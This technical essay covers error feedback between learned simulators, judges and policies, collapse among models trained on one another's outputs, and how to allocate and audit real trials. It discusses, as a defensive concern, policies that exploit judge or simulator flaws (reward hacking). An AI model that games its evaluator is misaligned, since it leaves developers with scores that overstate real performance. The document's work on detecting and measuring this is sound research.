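A pull of just over 0.09 on both parts restores stability, since 1 − 1/1.1 is about 0.091. Correcting only one part takes a pull of about 0.23, because the other part keeps returning error to it. The table shows how these thresholds change if each part keeps more of its own error:

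| Own error kept per round | Growth without correction | Pull needed on each part | Pull needed on one part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 1.05 | 1.25 | 0.20 | No pull is enough |

In the last row, the uncorrected part's error grows by 5% a round even if the other part is perfect.

Splitting the correction between the simulator and the judge also leaves less error once the loop is stable. If each keeps 0.9 of its own error per round and gets a pull of 0.15, both errors settle at about 15s. If the simulator gets a pull of 0.3 and the judge gets none, the simulator's error settles at about 27s and the judge's at about 63s.

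Reducing how strongly the models influence one another can stabilise the loop without adding real data. Without correction, the growth factor is 0.9 plus the square root of the product of the two cross-influences. If both are 0.2, reducing just one to below 0.05 brings the factor below 1, which stabilises the loop. The simulators in *VLAW* and *Rollback* train only on real recordings, so the judge's mistakes can affect them only by changing what the policy does.

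The recursion is linear, so doubling an error doubles its effect on the next round. A policy that searches for errors can violate this assumption, because a flaw in the simulator may have no effect for several rounds and then a large one as soon as the policy finds it.

### Collapse among interacting learners

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) proves which models in a network need a connection to real data. In the network, an arrow runs from model A to model B if B trains on A's output. In each round, every model with an incoming arrow trains on new samples from its sources. A source with no incoming arrow never changes, and can be either real data or a frozen model trained on real data.

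By their definition, a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to the error it would have with the same number of real samples. This happens in exactly two cases:

- No chain of arrows leads to the model from an unchanging source.
- A chain of arrows leads to the model from another model that has no such source.

The proof covers linear regression and, for large samples, a family of methods that includes logistic and Poisson regression.

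A model can collapse even when most of its data is real if the rest comes from models that train only on one another. Suppose the error variance of those models' output rises by one unit per round. A model that takes half its data from them and half from reality inherits a quarter of that variance. With 90% real data, it inherits a hundredth, so its error variance grows more slowly but still without limit.

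Wu and colleagues show that letting one more model in a network learn from another can make every model much less accurate. In one network, a frozen model supplied data to four others, one of which also trained on real data. Over 50 rounds, every model's error stayed below 5 times its real-data benchmark. When the researchers let the frozen model learn from one of the others, the errors of all five models passed 10 times the benchmark within a few rounds, and the largest passed 80 times. Image generators trained in the same two networks behaved similarly, although the paper's proof doesn't cover them.

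The theorem implies that some learners don't need their own real data. A policy can train entirely on imagined rollouts, as DreamerV3's does, if its simulator keeps training on real transitions. Real data should go first to any group of models that train only on one another's outputs, because their errors spread to every model that learns from them.

However, Wu and colleagues assume that all the models are learning the same thing. A simulator learns what will happen, while a judge learns whether the result is good, so the judge doesn't get real verdicts just because the network links it to real transitions. A developer should draw one network for transitions and another for verdicts. In the verdict network, a judge that retrains only on its own scores has no unchanging source, even if the simulator receives thousands of real recordings.

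The theorem also requires no minimum share of real data, unlike the two-part recursion, because Wu and colleagues' learners average the data they receive and so don't magnify its errors. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) allows for magnification. For each pair of models, it multiplies how strongly the receiving model amplifies errors in its synthetic data by the fraction of that data that comes from the other model. The products form a table like the coefficients 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 above. If the growth factor for the whole table is below 1, the loop returns to its resting point after a small disturbance.

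This condition holds only if every model shrinks its own recycled error and every cycle of models shrinks the error that travels around it. But the condition can fail even when each cycle, checked separately, shrinks its error. In the two-part example, error shrinks to 0.9 of its size when a part recycles its own and to 0.04 when it travels to the other part and back, yet the total error grows by a factor of 1.1 each round.

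Wei and colleagues' condition guarantees stability, but a loop that fails it may still be stable. They also retrained four image generators on one another's output. More synthetic data worsened image quality in every network they tested, but they ran each image experiment only once. Neither theory includes a policy that searches for the other models' mistakes.

### Five uses of a real sample

A developer can use a real sample to fit the simulator, start rollouts, update the policy, correct the judge or audit the loop. These uses act on different errors:

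| Use | Error it can remove | Error it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the simulator | Wrong predictions for the situations sampled and similar ones | Wrong verdicts on correctly predicted outcomes |
| Starting rollouts | Error that would build up before the rollout reached that state | Error within the rollout |
| Updating the policy | Some of the bad habits learned from simulated outcomes | The simulator and judge errors behind those habits |
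| Correcting the judge | Approval of the kinds of bad outcome that the labels cover | Simulated successes that would fail in reality |
| Auditing | None, but it reveals the combined effect of errors in all parts | All of them, until the developer acts on the result |

Updating the policy with real data often reduces the effects of a problem without fixing its cause. For the humanoid whose simulator predicted no reward, raising the share of real data in the policy's updates from 5% to 50% recovered only half of the true reward. Repairing the simulator recovered all of it at either share.

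A real sample used to correct the simulator can improve every later rollout that passes through a similar situation, while the same sample in the policy's training batch is one example among many. It is hard to do without some real data from the target system. *WorldSample* (2026) trains policies on real robots with the help of generated transitions. Its pretrained video model predicted poorly on the target robot until it had adapted to data from that robot.

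The benefit of more simulator data also diminishes. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) divided a fixed pool of Rubik's Cube data between learning how the cube behaves and learning to solve it. Accuracy peaked when one eighth of the pool went to learning the cube's behaviour, then fell as the solving stage ran short of data. When the solving stage kept a fixed amount of data, extra data on the cube's behaviour only helped. The study had no separate simulator or judge, so the one-eighth figure may not apply to a robot. It does show that spending data on one stage can look harmful only because it leaves less for another.

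Most of the five uses can share the same data. In *VLAW*, one labelled attempt can train the simulator and the judge, provide a starting image for rollouts and, if it succeeds, train the policy. R-Few also used its human examples in both prompts and training, so we can't tell from its results which use helped. Only auditing needs separate samples, because a model usually does better on cases it trained on than on new ones.

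These uses also need different resources. Correcting the simulator takes robot time, but a person can label imagined videos for the judge while the robot is idle.

### Choosing which samples to collect

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why even unlimited labels on an old policy's answers may not make a judge accurate on a new policy's answers. If the judge is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, training on those labels gives it the best fit to the old answers, and it may fit the new ones poorly.

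Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse, but the judge can only fit a straight line between length and quality. If the old policy never writes more than 300 words, the judge learns that longer is better, and a million more labels on that policy's answers would not change this. Once the policy starts writing 600-word answers, a few dozen labels on those would begin to correct the judge.

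It is less clear whether selecting the most uncertain cases also helps. Asghari and colleagues had the policy write sixteen answers to each prompt. One version of their method collected a preference between two of these answers chosen at random. The full version, which achieved the tenfold reduction in labels, used an ensemble's uncertainty about the reward to guide the choice. However, they simulated the human rater with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the reduction may differ with real people.

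In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found almost no benefit from selecting which prompts and answer pairs to compare. They trained policies with up to 7 billion parameters using DPO, with new preferences on the current policy's answers. Their selection method chose prompts where the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in estimated reward. Policies trained this way won no more comparisons than policies trained on random choices, and each update took about 20 times as long.

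Selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, when it was trained for harmlessness. With random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its accuracy changed by less than half a point.

The two studies used different selection rules, and Oh and colleagues had no separate reward model to improve. In both, even the random pairs came from the current policy, so the case for sampling from the current policy is stronger than the case for any particular measure of uncertainty. The time spent on selection matters less for robots, because a few seconds of computation is short compared with a trial that takes minutes.

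Disagreement between models also does not reveal errors they all share, and training can remove disagreement without making the models more accurate. By Wei and colleagues' formula, two models that give equal weight to their own real data and to each other's output end up at most a third as far apart as their real data. Two judges that train on each other's verdicts could converge in this way, and a rule that requests labels where judges disagree would then request fewer.

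Random trials of the current policy can reveal errors that no model detects. If a shared error affects 5% of attempts, 100 random trials have a 99% chance of including at least one case. If it affects 1%, the chance is 63%. Rarer errors need a more targeted search. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking outputs that earn an unusually high reward but have weak support from independent checks. These outputs are good candidates for real tests because training reinforces them.

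When a developer targets trials at likely failures, the results have to be weighted by how common each kind of situation is. Suppose a warning flags 10% of situations, and the policy fails in 40% of those and 5% of the rest. Its true failure rate is 8.5%, but if half the trials come from flagged situations, the unweighted rate is 22.5%. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to target robot tests by choosing camera angles, table heights and object positions within a budget of 100 trials.

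### How large an audit needs to be

For a random sample of n independent cases and a true rate p, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Cases checked | Margin for a rate near 50% | Margin for a rate near 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 4.3 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 0.4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. An audit of 400 cases can detect a 50-point gap between the judge and the truth, but it can't reliably detect a 2-point improvement. The cases also have to be independent, so four answers to each of 100 problems give a developer less information than one answer to each of 400.

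Some rates depend on only part of the sample. If a policy is right 90% of the time, an audit of 400 cases contains about 40 wrong answers. If the judge accepts about half of those 40, the estimate of its false-positive rate is uncertain by about 15 points either way.

When an answer key makes checking nearly effortless, researchers can check every answer in a training loop. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a key withheld from their judge to record whether each of the 25,600 answers in every training run was correct. This let them track the gap between the judge's assessments and the truth throughout training.

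Where labels are expensive, a judge can stretch them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the problem that a small labelled set gives a noisy estimate, while judge scores on a large set give a biased one. A simple way to combine them is:

estimated accuracy = judge's acceptance rate on all outputs − judge–truth gap on the audited outputs

If a judge accepts 70% of 20,000 outputs, and its acceptance rate on 400 audited outputs is 12 points too high, subtracting the excess gives an estimate of 58%. When the true rate is near 50%, a judge that is wrong on 10% of cases, equally often in each direction, makes 400 human labels about as informative as 1,000. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human labels are needed when they are combined with a judge's verdicts. A badly exploited judge does not reduce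 that number. After self-play in Zhou's loop, for example, correcting the judge's rate this way would give a noisier estimate than using the audited answers alone.

Proving that a judge is safe to optimise against takes far more data than measuring a rate. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on how much a panel of judges can overrate the answer it selects. They estimated the panel's error variance on GSM8K from 80 pairs of answers. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the typical estimated variance of 0.017, so the limit was valid but too loose to be useful. A useful limit would have required about 100,000 pairs.

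### Why an audit loses its independence

An audit gives an unbiased estimate only if nobody has used its cases to shape or choose the model it measures. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a policy, all with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 400 cases. Each result is typically off by 2.5 points. If these errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured success rates will be about 54.7% on average. Testing all the versions on the same cases makes their errors more alike, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

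The remedy is to test the chosen version on new cases. The same problem arises when a developer uses an audit to decide when to stop training, which judge to use or where to set an acceptance threshold. Chu and colleagues, for example, used their benchmarks to decide when to end each run, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

The data behind Afrin and Shihab's limit must likewise be separate from the data used to build the panel and from the later search. Some of their results also hold for a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the judges stay well calibrated during that search. They warn that this condition can fail when the policy and judges train together.

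A developer can audit the current models on a new batch of real data, record the result and only then release the batch for training. This gives one clean measurement per round without extra trials. The next audit needs another new batch.

### An allocation of 1,000 real trials

Suppose a developer has 1,000 robot trials for a single task and plans three rounds of practice in a simulator. A person labels every trial as a success or a failure. A reasonable starting plan is:

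| Trials | When | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Before the loop, with the starting policy | Fit the simulator and judge, start rollouts, and train the policy on successes |
| 100 in each of three rounds | After the policy has practised, in random conditions | Audit all the parts, then train them |
| 50 in each of three rounds | At the same time, in selected conditions | Train the parts |
| 250 | After the final policy update, in random conditions | Audit only |

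No experiment has tested this exact split. The first batch is the largest because in *WoVR*, recordings of the starting policy produced most of the gain. Later batches come from the updated policy because, in the same experiments, its attempts helped more than extra attempts by the old one. The 50 selected trials cover situations where the simulators disagree, or where the judge gives a high score that other checks don't support. The 100 random trials can expose errors that the models share.

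If the final policy succeeds about 80% of the time, the last audit measures that rate to within 5 percentage points. Each batch of 100 measures it only to within about 8, enough to detect a collapse but not a small decline. The developer should also have people label several hundred imagined rollouts for the judge, which takes no robot time.

The first results should change the plan. In their survey of simulators for robots, Wang and colleagues propose a deciding measurement for each kind of improvement. For a judge, it is how well predicted and actual outcomes agree on the policy's own actions. For a simulator, it is whether the known fault has improved without new errors on a fixed audit set. Applied to the robot, measurements like these suggest the following changes:

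| Result on new trials, before training on them | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| The simulator predicts old recordings well but new ones badly | Collect the next batch sooner and give new trials more weight |
| The simulator predicts both badly | Look for a fault in its design or training before collecting more |
| The judge accepts more failures than in the last round | Label more high-scoring rollouts and shorten the policy's practice |
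| Random trials reveal failures that no warning flagged | Make the 50 selected trials random too |
| Simulated success rises while real success falls | Return to the last good policy and correct both the simulator and the judge |
| Errors stay low and steady for two rounds | Skip a refresh and save its trials for later |

Wang and colleagues also warn that updating several parts at once makes it hard to tell which one improved. A simulator may seem more accurate only because the policy now avoids situations the simulator predicts badly. To check, the developer can replay new recordings in both the old and new simulators before either has trained on them. If both predict the recordings equally well, the apparent improvement came from the policy's change in behaviour, and the simulator still needs real data from the situations the policy now avoids.
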